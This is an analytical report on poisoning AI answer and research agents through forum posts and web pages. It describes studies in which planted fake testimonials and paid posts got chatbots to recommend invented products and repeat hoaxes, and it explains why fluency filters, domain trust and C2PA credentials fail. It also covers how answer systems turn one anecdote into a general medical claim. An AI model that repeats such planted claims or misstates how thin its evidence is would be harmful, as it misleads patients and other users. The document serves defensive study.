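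The thirteen words of poison make up about a third of the altered snippet. To test whether a longer page would weaken their effect, the researchers also gave the agents whole Reddit threads, typically about 1,000 words long, with about 130 words of poison at the end. The poison was between 0.5% and 3.9% of everything the agents retrieved, yet 30% to 53% of exposed runs still mentioned the product. Dilution probably fails here, as it does with a backdoor, because the rest of the thread contains nothing against the invented product.

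That is also why these results don't apply directly to the warfarin question, where the model would probably receive official pages that contradict the poisoned text.

All three agents used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024 that is far weaker than the models in current products. A stronger model might be more likely to discount a lone recommendation, but the experiment didn't test one. The simulation also always included the added sentence in the snippet when the page came up. On the live web, the search engine chooses which lines of a long thread to show, and a moderator may already have deleted the comment.

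Zhang and colleagues couldn't intercept the searches of commercial agents, so they counted citations. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, but only 0.4% (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's equivalent. An agent may use pages that it doesn't cite, but on this evidence OpenAI's system would be a much worse target. Evidently, not every research agent needs to use forums heavily.

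### A supplement that doesn't exist

Supplement sellers have already noticed the opportunity. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that in June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, which some companies sell on a grey market for fitness or longevity. "Companies are using us for AEO," the moderators wrote, meaning AI-engine optimization, another name for generative engine optimization (GEO).

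Zhang and colleagues then tested this kind of advice. They collected 460 questions from supplement forums in which people were trying to make a decision, using phrases such as "should I take" or "is it safe". They kept only questions about substances for which authoritative evidence is thin or absent. The planted sentence imitated a personal story whose writer had found the substance disappointing, switched to a fictitious one, and noticed more energy and better recovery.

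Co-STORM received the planted text in 99 of the 460 runs (21.5%), and 46 of its reports named the invented substance. That is 10% of all reports and 46.5% of those from runs that received the text. A smaller share of runs received it than in the main experiment, perhaps because these questions were more varied.

The researchers describe these reports as recommending the substance, though the wording can be more guarded. In their example, the report says that some dissatisfied users had switched to the invented substance "for better results". This accurately describes what the page contained, but a reader choosing a supplement will take it as a suggestion, and she has no way of knowing that "some users" is based on one sentence from one account.

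### Why fluency filters failed

Some earlier attacks on retrieval systems used a program to search for the string of words with the strongest effect. These strings were often garbled, so defenders could detect them by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. The Cornell researchers tested three perplexity filters on 300 snippets with planted text and 300 ordinary ones of the same length.

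The planted snippets were more fluent than the ordinary ones because a language model had written them, whereas people on forums make typing errors, leave out words and use odd abbreviations. A filter that discarded improbable text would therefore have removed honest comments and kept the advertisements.

Reversing the filter so that it discards unusually smooth text wouldn't help much. The researchers measured each filter's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen planted snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best filter reached only 0.675 with its ranking reversed. It would put about one pair in three in the wrong order, and the ordinary text it wrongly flagged would be text that people had written carefully.

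The researchers also looked for signs of poisoning in the finished reports. A poisoned report and a clean report on the same question were more alike than two clean reports on different questions in the same topic. They conclude that checking the output for similarity or odd style is ineffective, but the comparison is weak evidence, because two reports on the same question should be more alike anyway. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. In everyday use, though, the operator has no clean report to compare with.

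Another option is to have a language model judge each snippet before the agent uses it. Judging only snippets from user-generated pages would add an estimated 7% to 11% to the number of model calls, but the researchers did not test how accurate the judgments would be. Blocking the eight platforms stopped the attack but also removed the honest advice on them.

### Real posts and commercial products

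The simulation couldn't show whether real posts would survive moderation, enter search results and reach the products people use. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University tested this on ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese products, including Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers avoided health, finance and politics so as not to mislead anyone on an important matter.

They began by asking each product 120 questions and recording the sources, which gave 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. The share of citations that went to the 20 most-cited domains ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Wenxin. Reddit was the most-cited domain on Google AI and Grok. On average, 8.2 of each product's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish something. Some products also cited their own company's sites more than other products did. ByteDance's Doubao took 25.9% of its citations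 from ByteDance domains, 13.5 times the share those domains received elsewhere.

The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms. On 15 of them, both steps were easy or moderately difficult. Reddit was one of the harder ones, because strict moderators delete posts and new accounts need karma, a score based on other users' votes. An attacker on Reddit may therefore need more than the free account and the minute of time assumed in the Cornell experiment.

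For the main experiment, Liu and colleagues published 27 articles across nine platforms that the products often cited. A third of the articles described an invented concept, another third an invented product, and the rest took a position in an existing debate. Each contained distinctive phrases or figures so that the researchers could recognise its content in an answer even if the answer did not link to the article.

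Eight of the ten products cited the articles on the invented concept within seven days. Once a product had started citing them, 62.9% of its later answers on the concept linked to one of the articles but only 32.2% contained a marker, so a system can cite a page without repeating its distinctive claims. For the existing debate, only three products ever cited the articles, and the corresponding figures were 18.8% and 3.5%. Competition from older pages can't be the only reason for these lower figures, because the invented product had no older pages to compete with, yet only three products cited the articles on it and markers appeared in 4.7% of later answers.

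In a further trial with ten more invented topics, nine produced at least one citation or marker.

The choice of site made a large difference. The researchers wrote five pairs of closely matched articles and published one of each pair on a site that the products often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The often-cited site produced the first result every time. At best, a rarely cited site needed 20 posts to get any result, and 40 posts on a blog that the researchers hosted got none within a week. These products already seem, in effect, to give some domains more weight than others, but a new account benefits from a reputation that the site acquired through other people's pages.

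Deleting a post doesn't immediately remove it from answers either. The researchers deleted all 27 articles after 11 days, but Doubao was still citing those about the invented concept on day 15, when the experiment ended. If a moderator removed a dangerous comment about warfarin, an answer system might keep repeating it for some days.

Liu and colleagues say that they do not claim reliable control over arbitrary answers, rankings or recommendations. Their experiments mostly used invented or obscure topics, so they are good evidence that a stranger can supply an answer where none existed, but much weaker evidence that a stranger can displace a well-established one.

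### Optimization for sale

Companies now sell this as a service. Liu and colleagues found 13 that offered generative engine optimization (GEO) or closely related services. In the English-speaking market, starting prices ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. Most companies offered to monitor what answer systems say about a client and to write suitable content, and a minority also offered to spread posts across several platforms.

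The Fudan team followed standard GEO advice in its articles, using short paragraphs, many subheadings, a question-and-answer section, and statistics or quotations that lend authority. These features make any claim look better supported, whether or not it is true, so a system that rates credibility by them will favour anyone who uses them.

The researchers paid $14 to a vendor at the less respectable end of the trade. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had published 13 posts on five platforms about the made-up topic, an imaging technique called PedoSAT. The accounts had previously posted about various unrelated businesses, so a rule against new accounts would not have stopped them. Doubao cited one of the posts within the hour and repeated some of the invented details. A single purchase on a harmless topic is not enough to estimate how often such services succeed.

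Investigators could look for clusters of nearly identical posts and for accounts that suddenly change subject, though neither sign proves that anyone paid for the posts or that the content is false. An answer system that has retrieved only one of the 13 posts may lack the information to notice the pattern.

### Data voids

The invented concept is an extreme case of a data void, a question that few good pages answer, like the one about eating rocks. If the NHS has never written about the subject, the poisoner has no NHS page to outrank.

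Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who poisoned chatbots' answers as a demonstration. The journalist spent 20 minutes writing a page for his personal website that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. He placed himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite Schneier's title, the chatbots had almost certainly retrieved the page, because a day is far too short for a developer to have trained a model on it.

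The journalist's one page succeeded where the Fudan team's 40 blog posts failed. Perhaps his site was already well established in search engines, or perhaps the products he tried were less selective about sources for that kind of question.

A void can also be a small gap in a well-covered subject. Many official pages warn against taking St John's wort with warfarin. But suppose a seller launches an extract of the herb under a new brand name and claims that it doesn't affect other medicines. No regulator will have mentioned that brand yet. A search for its name and "warfarin" might find the seller's page and a few planted comments, while the general warning, which still applies, ranks lower because it doesn't contain the name.

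### The Pravda network

The best-known dispute about deliberate poisoning concerns Pravda, a network of about 150 websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the sites mostly republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers.

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit by Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. They asked ten chatbots about false claims the Moscow-based network had spread and reported that the chatbots repeated them 33% of the time. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, the chatbots identified the claims as disinformation in 48.2% of cases and gave inconclusive answers in 18.2%.

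Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network was deliberately targeting AI systems, citing the 3.6 million articles it published in 2024. Other writers call this tactic "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text in the hope that language models will train on it or retrieve it. The number of articles is evidence of effort, but it doesn't measure how many of them ever affected an answer.

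Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this interpretation in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims, four times each in Manchester and four times each in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), and four of those used the links to support the false claim.

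The choice of questions may account for part of the gap between 33% and 5%. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard used obscure questions, designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and did not publish the full set. They also say the audit mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false. This last criticism is puzzling because The Decoder gives a separate figure for debunked claims, but outsiders can't tell whether it is right without NewsGuard's rules for classifying answers.

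The argument for data voids rests on which questions produced the 34 links. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard and produced 14 links. Another five closely matched very specific Pravda stories, such as ones about biological laboratories, and produced the other 20. The remaining three, about widely debunked claims, produced none. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of question, so the chatbots must have cited Pravda because they could find little else.

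That reasoning is only half convincing, because successful grooming might produce this same pattern. Anyone who wanted to influence chatbots would do best on subjects that reputable outlets had neglected. Alyukov and colleagues themselves acknowledge that someone can create a data void artificially. In *Talking points*, an investigation for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) writes that hostile states may attempt grooming by targeting data voids. "Grooming" refers to a publisher's purpose and "data void" to the state of the web when someone asks a question, so both terms can apply to the same answer. Ridl, which publishes analysis of Russia, likewise finds no contradiction between the two sets of results.

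The links are also weak evidence about training. A model that had learnt a falsehood from its training corpus could repeat it without linking to anything, and 17 of the 21 false answers did not rely on a Pravda link. Gemini gave two thirds of the false answers, while Copilot gave nearly all the links to Pravda. The study can't show whether Gemini learnt the claims in training, retrieved them from other sites, or went along with the premise of the question.

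Alyukov and colleagues argue more convincingly that most people will seldom receive such an answer, because someone has to ask a very specific question on a neglected subject and the chatbot's safeguards must then fail. Neither NewsGuard's 33% nor the 5% is an estimate of what ordinary users encounter, since both teams started from known falsehoods. Data voids also tend to close once journalists write about a claim. In an informal retest described by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checks.

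Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines should detect queries with few reliable results and pass a warning to the chatbot along with the pages. The warning would also be useful for medical questions, because it would help with honest errors as well as planted ones. It would not help when a more reputable site repeats a false claim. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used Pravda pages as sources. A system that treated every Pravda domain as unreliable could still pick up the same claim from Wikipedia.

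### Poisoning as a joke

Some organised poisoners are neither selling anything nor backed by a government. In *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, Gray (August 2026) reported on a Reddit group that had gained 46,000 followers since it began in January. Gray calls it r/poison, while other reports call it r/poisonai. Its members post absurd claims as if they were facts. One example, from Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, is that American regulators have ruled vanilla soy lattes to be "legally three bean soup".

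The group belongs to a wider protest movement that, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, hopes to make future models less useful by spoiling their training text. The movement's best-known success, however, came through retrieval.

In June 2026 members of the group falsely posted that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies and that President Donald Trump had caught it from him and also died. Later that month, Search Assist, which writes answers for the search engine DuckDuckGo, showed users the claim that Trump had died of rabies on June 7. DuckDuckGo said that the feature had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the answer, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026).

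The database also records that the answer cited an article from a site called WKNA49, which had rewritten the joke as news, and an unrelated ABC News report. The answer did not cite the forum itself. Tom's Guide describes WKNA49 as an official news channel, but this is doubtful because the site's article passed on advice that a bite from the vice president would confer "superpowers". In any case, a rule that gave forums less weight would have missed the WKNA49 page because it looked like local news. Citing a real broadcaster as well made the answer look even better supported.

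Few people receive more press coverage than an American president, but no newspaper had a reason to write that Trump had not died of rabies, so a search for Trump and rabies would find mainly the hoax. According to Gray, the false answer also appeared when people asked only whether he was dead. That is a worse failure, because the web was full of recent news showing that he was alive.

Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that such attacks are "pretty effective" and do not require much text. One wrong answer that a search engine later corrected is weak evidence for such a general claim, but the Fudan experiments support it for subjects with little coverage.

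Reddit told Gray that its improved detection had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments and reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. It is hard to judge this result without knowing how many fakes Reddit missed. Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes the same effort, which targets concealed marketing. The rabies posts, like the old joke about glue, are a different problem for moderators because they deceive almost nobody on Reddit itself.

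## What a system can know about where a claim came from

The WKNA49 page about the president's death looked like local news, and an answer system would have needed more information about its origin to detect that it wasn't. Systems can use provenance signals such as domain names, bylines, votes and dates. These signals are all indirect evidence, because identifying who published a claim doesn't establish whether it is true.

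### Provenance, authenticity, reliability and truth

Provenance is where a text came from, especially who published it. A text is authentic if nobody has altered it since it was published. A source is reliable on a kind of question if its answers to such questions are usually correct. Whether a claim is true does not depend on who made it.

A reader can know where a text came from even if it is no longer authentic. Suppose a blog copies the NHS page on warfarin, credits the NHS, and accidentally drops the "not" from the advice on St John's wort. The blog's readers would know that the text came from the NHS, but they would be reading advice the NHS never gave.

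Authentic text can come from an unreliable source, as the warfarin comment does even if nobody has altered it. A reliable source can also be wrong. A medicines regulator writing about the herb before anyone noticed the interaction might have called the combination safe.

A claim can also be true without any of this support. If an anonymous commenter replies that the herb weakens warfarin, he is right, although a system has no reason to believe him.

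The main signals differ in how much text they cover, and an anonymous comment offers little on most of them:

| Signal | What it covers | What the warfarin comment offers |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | A whole site | The forum's address, which all its users share |
| Named author and credentials | A page or a comment | A pseudonym |
| Cryptographic signature | A file or a passage of text | Nothing |
| Links from other sites | A site or a page | Perhaps some links to the thread |
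| Editorial review | A page, sometimes a whole site | None before posting |
| Votes and account age | A comment and its author's account | A score and a posting history |
| Date | A page or a comment | The time of posting, if the system kept it |

### Domains, authors and editors

A domain name identifies whoever controls a site, but it is strong evidence only if the system already has some information about that owner. When a program fetches a page from nhs.uk over an encrypted connection, a certificate confirms that it has reached the holder of that name. The certificate is hard to forge, but a fraudster can register a respectable-sounding name for a few dollars, or buy an expired one that still has a good reputation. Google (2025), in its guidelines for the people who rate its search results, gives the example of "Now 8 News", a site that falsely reported the death of the singer Miley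 Cyrus.

A byline is weak evidence of who wrote a page, because anyone can type "Dr" in front of a name. Google's guidelines warn of invented authors with AI-generated portraits and of people who falsely claim to be medical professionals. A system could look the name up in a register of doctors, but a match wouldn't show that the doctor wrote the page. Google therefore tells raters to search for what independent sources write about a site or an author, and to trust those sources over the site's description of itself.

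Editorial review means that someone other than the author checked the text before publication. Proper review is expensive, but a publisher can add "medically reviewed by" to a page without doing it, so the label is about as reliable as the publisher's reputation. On a forum, most review happens after posting, when moderators remove bad comments. If a comment is still there, a moderator may have approved of it or may never have read it.

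### Signed content

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, has designed a more formal signal called Content Credentials. As C2PA (2025) describes it, a camera or software records statements about a file, such as its creation time and edit history. It adds a hash of the file, like those that protect image datasets, and signs the record with a secret key. An approved authority certifies the key. Anyone who receives the file can check the hash and the signature.

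C2PA states that a valid credential does not make the recorded statements true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that the signature certifies only which key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. A supplement seller could sign a page that falsely calls St John's wort safe to take with warfarin, and the signature would still be valid.

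The signature may not identify the seller either. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, trust depends on the signer's identity, but the signer is typically a product. According to a C2PA FAQ, only products approved by its conformance programme can get certificates from the trusted authorities. Slides from C2PA (2024) describe the approach as "The How not the Who". The coalition had removed references to human and organisational identity from its core specification and left them to a separate working group. A basic credential on the warfarin comment might therefore show which app the commenter used, but not whether he is a pharmacist.

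C2PA designed its credentials mainly for pictures, sound and video, but announced that version 2.3 of the specification extended them to plain text documents. A software library, *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, can hide the credential in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. In principle, a passage could then carry its provenance from site to site. But any change to the text invalidates the credential, and answer systems often work from snippets or from text extracted from web pages. Programs that clean text for training might also delete the invisible characters.

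Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found more basic problems in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the specification. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, they concluded that it fails to meet even its own security claims. An attacker can replace the trusted timestamp without detection, because nothing in the signed data refers to it. Some information can also lie outside the protected part of a file. The researchers changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location without a warning.

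The specification also lets checking tools ignore whether an authority has revoked a certificate. One photographer had shown how to make a Nikon camera sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues object that C2PA's conformance programme, which C2PA presents as assurance that products work correctly, relies largely on manufacturers' reports about themselves. They think the system is promising but advise against relying on it yet for journalism or legal evidence, and the same caution surely applies to medical advice.

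Even a flawless signature would do little against someone who removes it. C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms routinely strip credentials when they resize or convert files, so a missing credential doesn't show that someone tampered with the file. The blog that dropped "not" from the NHS's advice would look like any other unsigned page.

A system that distrusted everything unsigned would be unfair to people with good reasons for anonymity, such as patients describing an illness they have hidden from an employer. According to the World Privacy Forum, C2PA acknowledges in its own documentation that its technology could cause people to lose control over personal information and help others suppress speech.

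### Links, votes and dates

A link shows that somebody thought a page was worth pointing to. Search engines have long treated links as a kind of recommendation, although people also link to pages to mock or refute them. A coordinated group can easily forge this signal, as pranksters did when they used links to attach the phrase "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography. Links also rarely distinguish between comments, because most people link to the whole thread.

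Votes on individual comments show that readers liked them, perhaps because they were funny or came first. Popularity is reasonable evidence about restaurants but poor evidence about warfarin, because voters cannot measure the drug in the commenter's blood.

Votes and account histories are also for sale. The $14 vendor in Liu and colleagues' experiment posted from accounts that had a history of promoting unrelated businesses. Google warns its raters that anyone can contribute customer reviews, including the owner of the business or someone the owner has hired, and the same is true of votes.

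Dates are harder to fake on a forum than on a private website, because the forum's software records the time of posting, while a website's owner can type any date. A recent date is useful when medical advice has changed, but it can also mislead, since a copied page usually has a later date than the original.

### Google's standards for health pages

Google's raters have to combine these signals into a judgement about each page. Their guidelines set especially high standards for topics that could seriously affect someone's health, finances or safety, which Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL). These clearly include when to go to an emergency room, while how often to replace a toothbrush is a borderline case.

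Raters consider the creator's experience, expertise and authoritativeness, and above all whether the page is trustworthy, which Google abbreviates to E-E-A-T. Google added experience in December 2022 to recognise content from people who have used a product or visited a place (Google, 2022).

Forums contain a lot of experience, and several other rules suit them too. A username is acceptable identification for an author. If raters find nothing about an ordinary person's reputation, they should not count this for or against the page, but they should examine everything else more closely. A long discussion can also earn credit for the combined effort of its many contributors.

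For health topics, however, the guidelines distinguish between sharing an experience and giving advice. A sincere forum discussion about coping with liver cancer treatment can rate highly, but a comparison of treatments and the life expectancy under each should come from experts. A woman who has been through pregnancy can explain how to arrange pillows, but not which sleeping pills are safe. Even shared experience must be safe and consistent with "well-established expert consensus" to rate highly.

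This distinction is sensible, but the warfarin comment fits both sides of it. "Took both for six months and was fine" describes an experience, but it also works as advice because the patient had asked whether she could take both. A rater who knows the official guidance can see that the comment is dangerous. A system that only rewards signs of first-hand experience would give it a higher score, because it applies Google's criterion without the condition that makes it safe.

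It is unclear how far Google's search engine itself behaves like this. According to Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search*, ratings don't directly change a page's position. The company uses them to measure how well its systems work.

### One domain, many authors

The most useful signals for judging a publisher apply to a whole site, but the claim being judged may be a single sentence by one of its users. On Reddit's medical forum r/AskDocs, moderators verify some physicians and label their accounts, but a verified physician's warning there about St John's wort has the same domain as a joke elsewhere on Reddit about putting glue on pizza.

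Suppose 5% of a forum's replies about drug interactions come from verified professionals, who are right 95% of the time, and everyone else is right 60% of the time. The forum is then right about 62% of the time. A system that applied this figure to every reply would greatly underrate the professionals and slightly overrate everyone else.

The same difficulty affects reputable sites. Google's guidelines show a page on the U.S. Green Building Council's website where spammers had repeated "Buy Xanax" with a link, hoping the organisation's reputation would raise the page in search results. Other reputable sites knowingly sell space to advertisers or let readers publish. Google therefore tells raters to check every page for harm, including pages on government and university sites.

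The boundaries of a site can be unclear. Google treats Harvard Medical School's section of harvard.edu as a separate site, but lets raters choose whether a page on finance.yahoo.com belongs to Yahoo Finance or to Yahoo. Reputation also varies by subject, so a site that is an excellent source of funny videos may be a terrible source of financial advice.

Judging a claim by its domain can also underrate good sources. If a medicines regulator posts a warning on a social media platform, the warning comes from the same domain as millions of anonymous opinions. In such cases, Google advises investigating the person or organisation behind the account. An answer system can do this only if it has kept the account's name.

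A system that works with individual comments needs signals about each one. On a forum, these are mainly votes, position in the thread, the account's history and the wording. An audit of Reddit's own answer system provides some evidence about what happens when a system chooses among comments.

### Which comments Reddit Answers selects

Reddit Answers searches posts and comments across Reddit and writes a single reply with quotations and links. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) of the University of Illinois used a language model to shorten Reddit posts into 10,000 questions worded like search queries. The posts came from 20 forums where people seek advice or support, including r/AskDocs and r/WomensHealth. The researchers submitted each question three times and collected the threads behind the 30,000 answers. Those threads contained 14.68 million comments.

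They then compared the comments that the system listed or quoted with others from the same thread, which controls for differences in topic between threads. They report the results as odds ratios. If a comment's probability of selection is p, its odds are p / (1 − p), and an odds ratio of 2 doubles those odds. The last column below applies each ratio to a comment that would otherwise have a 5% chance of selection.

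| Feature of the comment | Odds ratio | Chance of selection, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score within the thread* | 2.88 | 13.2% |
| Direct reply to the post | 1.97 | 9.4% |
| Greater length* | 1.79 | 8.6% |
| More formal wording* | 1.49 | 7.3% |
| More directive wording, such as "should" and "must"* | 1.07 | 5.3% |
| More language of personal experience* | 0.79 | 4.0% |
| Official moderator comment | 0.01 | 0.05% |

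*For an increase of one standard deviation.

Popularity matters most in which comments the system selects. The typical selected comment scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the typical unselected comment. Selected comments also came earlier, a median of 1.2 hours after the post, compared with 5.9 hours for unselected ones. The preference for directive wording is real but very small, and formality matters much more.

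These are associations, and they may exist partly because popular, formal comments answer the question better. When Goyal and colleagues looked only at direct replies to the post, the preference for formality and the penalty for personal experience both shrank but did not disappear. Popularity does not fully explain the penalty for personal experience either. A commenter's karma had no clear overall association with selection, and account age had only a slight one.

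This pattern of selection is bad for corrections. A pharmacist who sees the warfarin comment will probably reply underneath it some hours later, and both the delay and the position make her reply less likely to be selected. Replies deep in a thread are especially unlikely to be selected, as are comments that readers have voted down, which could include her warning if the forum's regulars dislike it.

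Moderators have even less chance of correcting the record, because the system almost never selected their official comments or those they had pinned. Many of these comments just remind people of the rules, so leaving them out is usually sensible, but a system that ignores them all will also miss a moderator's warning that a popular reply is dangerous.

The system also retrieves posts from outside the forum that best fits the question. A typical answer drew on about seven forums, and fewer than a fifth of the retrieved posts came from the one where the question originated. For questions from smaller forums, about two thirds of the posts came from larger ones. A question first posted to r/AskDocs might therefore get an answer based partly on posts from forums that don't verify physicians.

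Asking the same question again may retrieve different evidence. Two attempts a few hours apart retrieved exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time for questions from large forums and 24.6% for those from small forums. When the posts were the same, the answers were usually almost identical, so most of the variation comes from retrieval. A patient who repeats her question and gets the same reassurance might take it as confirmation, even though both answers may be based on the same comments.

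### How "I was fine" becomes "it is fine"

After selecting comments, Reddit Answers rewrites them in a single voice. Goyal and colleagues found that, for 1,000 of the questions, first-person singular words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but 0.06% of the answers. The same kind of words made up 0.3% of GPT-4o mini's answers to those questions and 0.9% of GPT-5's, when the researchers required both models to search the web.

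These figures exaggerate the loss of provenance, because an answer can omit first-person words and still show that its evidence is one person's story, as in "One commenter took both and was fine." The decline in past-tense language, from 2.7% to 0.9%, is stronger evidence of the loss. It suggests that the answers often replaced accounts of what happened to somebody with statements about what happens in general.

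The warfarin comment could change in this way through a series of small edits:

- "I took both and was fine."
- "Some users took both and were fine."
- "Some users find the combination fine."
- "The combination is generally fine."

The first edit changes one man to several, and the second changes an event to a continuing state. The third removes any mention of the users. Each version resembles the one before, but the last is a medical claim that the commenter never made.

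The original wording was itself a provenance signal that the patient could read without technical help. She could tell from "I" that the evidence was a single person, and from "was fine" that he was judging by how he felt, so she might have wondered whether he had had a blood test. "The combination is generally fine" gives her no reason to wonder, and "generally" suggests that somebody has looked at many cases. Goyal and colleagues call this "evidentiary flattening", because one person's experience is worded the same way as a claim that many comments support.

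Hedging words were slightly more common in the answers than in the comments, and expressions of certainty were slightly less common. But a patient can learn from a hedge only that the rule may have exceptions, not that it came from one anonymous account.

Some claims had no identifiable source. The researchers broke a sample of answers into 2,000 claims and used two automatic methods to look for support in the comments. Neither method found support for 8.7% of the claims, and at least one found none for 31.1%. The methods disagreed too often to establish the true rate of unsupported claims.

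Reddit Answers links its quotations to the original comments, so a careful reader can recover much of what the rewriting removed. The audit didn't test how many readers follow the links, or whether the change of voice affects their decisions. But an answer can describe the source in its own text. "One anonymous commenter took both for six months and felt fine" is only a few words longer than "The combination is generally fine", and it lets the patient see how little evidence there is.

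## Estimating how reliable a source is

A patient who reads that one anonymous commenter took St John's wort with warfarin and felt fine still has to decide how much that counts against official guidance. A system that settles the disagreement for her needs a number for how reliable each source is. For a yes-or-no claim such as "St John's wort is safe to take with warfarin", probability theory gives an exact rule for combining these numbers, but obtaining them is much harder than combining them.

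### Odds and weights

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Suppose a source gives the right answer with probability r, whichever answer that is. It will then support a true claim with probability r and a false one with probability 1 − r. By Bayes' rule, its support changes the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × r / (1 − r)

If the source rejects the claim, the odds are divided by the same factor. Each further independent source contributes a factor of its own. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so a source has the weight

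w = ln( r / (1 − r) )

and a system can add up the weights on each side. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero. At 0.6 the weight is 0.41, and at 0.95 it is 2.94. Below one half it is negative, because a source that is usually wrong is evidence for the opposite answer.

According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that this is the best possible rule when the voters are independent and their reliabilities are known. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that the same weights are optimal for combining yes-or-no answers from several language models.

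The reliabilities in this example are made up. Before reading anything, the system assigns equal probability to the combination being safe or unsafe. Official guidance, with a reliability of 0.95, advises against it. Anonymous commenters, each with a reliability of 0.6, call it safe.

| Evidence | Calculation | Odds against the combination | Probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance alone | 0.95 / 0.05 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
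| Guidance and three independent comments | 19 / 1.5³ | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| Guidance and eight independent comments | 19 / 1.5⁸ | 0.74 to 1 | 43% |
| Guidance and eight comments by one person | 19 / 1.5 | 12.7 to 1 | 93% |

Eight weak sources can therefore overturn a strong one, but only if they are independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the combination was safe could learn nothing from one comment about what the others said. If one person wrote all eight, the last seven add nothing. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* shows more generally that a group of voters who always vote the same way is no more likely to be right than one of them, however large the group.

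Replacing eight commenters with one lowers the odds by a factor of 17. To get the same effect while still counting all eight, the system would have to lower their reliability from 0.6 to about 0.51, barely better than a coin toss. Independence matters as much as reliability here, but it is hard to judge when commenters are anonymous, because eight pseudonyms look the same whether they belong to eight people or one.

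A system can allow for this uncertainty. Let q be the probability, before it reads the comments, that one person wrote all eight. Together they then multiply the odds of "safe" by

[ (1 − q) × 0.6⁸ + q × 0.6 ] / [ (1 − q) × 0.4⁸ + q × 0.4 ]

If q is 10%, this factor is only 1.9, and the odds stay at about 10 to 1 against the combination. Even if q is 1%, they are 3.9 to 1 against. A small suspicion has such a large effect because eight separate people who are each right only 60% of the time would hardly ever all agree, so their agreement is a sign of a single author, provided nobody in the thread disagreed. Eight honest strangers therefore lose most of their weight, because they can't show that they are different people.

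Honest strangers can also make the same mistake. Patients can't feel their warfarin level falling, so they would write "I was fine" almost as often if the combination were dangerous. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 98% of people who take both would feel fine if it were safe and 95% if it were not. Each report then multiplies the odds that the combination is safe by 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, and eight reports only reduce the odds against it from 19 to 1 to about 15 to 1. A reliability of 0.6 is too high for such a report because it treats a personal experience as a judgement about the drug.

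### Trust that spreads through links

One way to estimate reliability is to start from a few sources that people have checked. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen did this in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004) for a search engine's index of 31 million sites. They examined 1,250 sites by hand and chose 178 as seeds, all with a clearly identifiable authority behind them, such as a government body, a university or a company.

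Trust then spreads from the seeds through links. The score of a site p is

t(p) = α × Σ t(q) / L(q) + (1 − α) × d(p)

where the sum covers every site q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of sites that q links to. The term d(p) is the site's share of the starting trust, which is zero unless p is a seed. The researchers set α to 0.85 and repeated the calculation 20 times. A site that links to a hundred others passes only a hundredth of its trust to each, and the trust fades with every step away from the seeds.

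The method worked well against spam. The researchers sorted the sites into 20 groups by score and found practically no spam in a sample from the top five groups. When they sorted the sites by PageRank, Google's link score, which has no trusted starting points, spam made up almost 20% of the second group.

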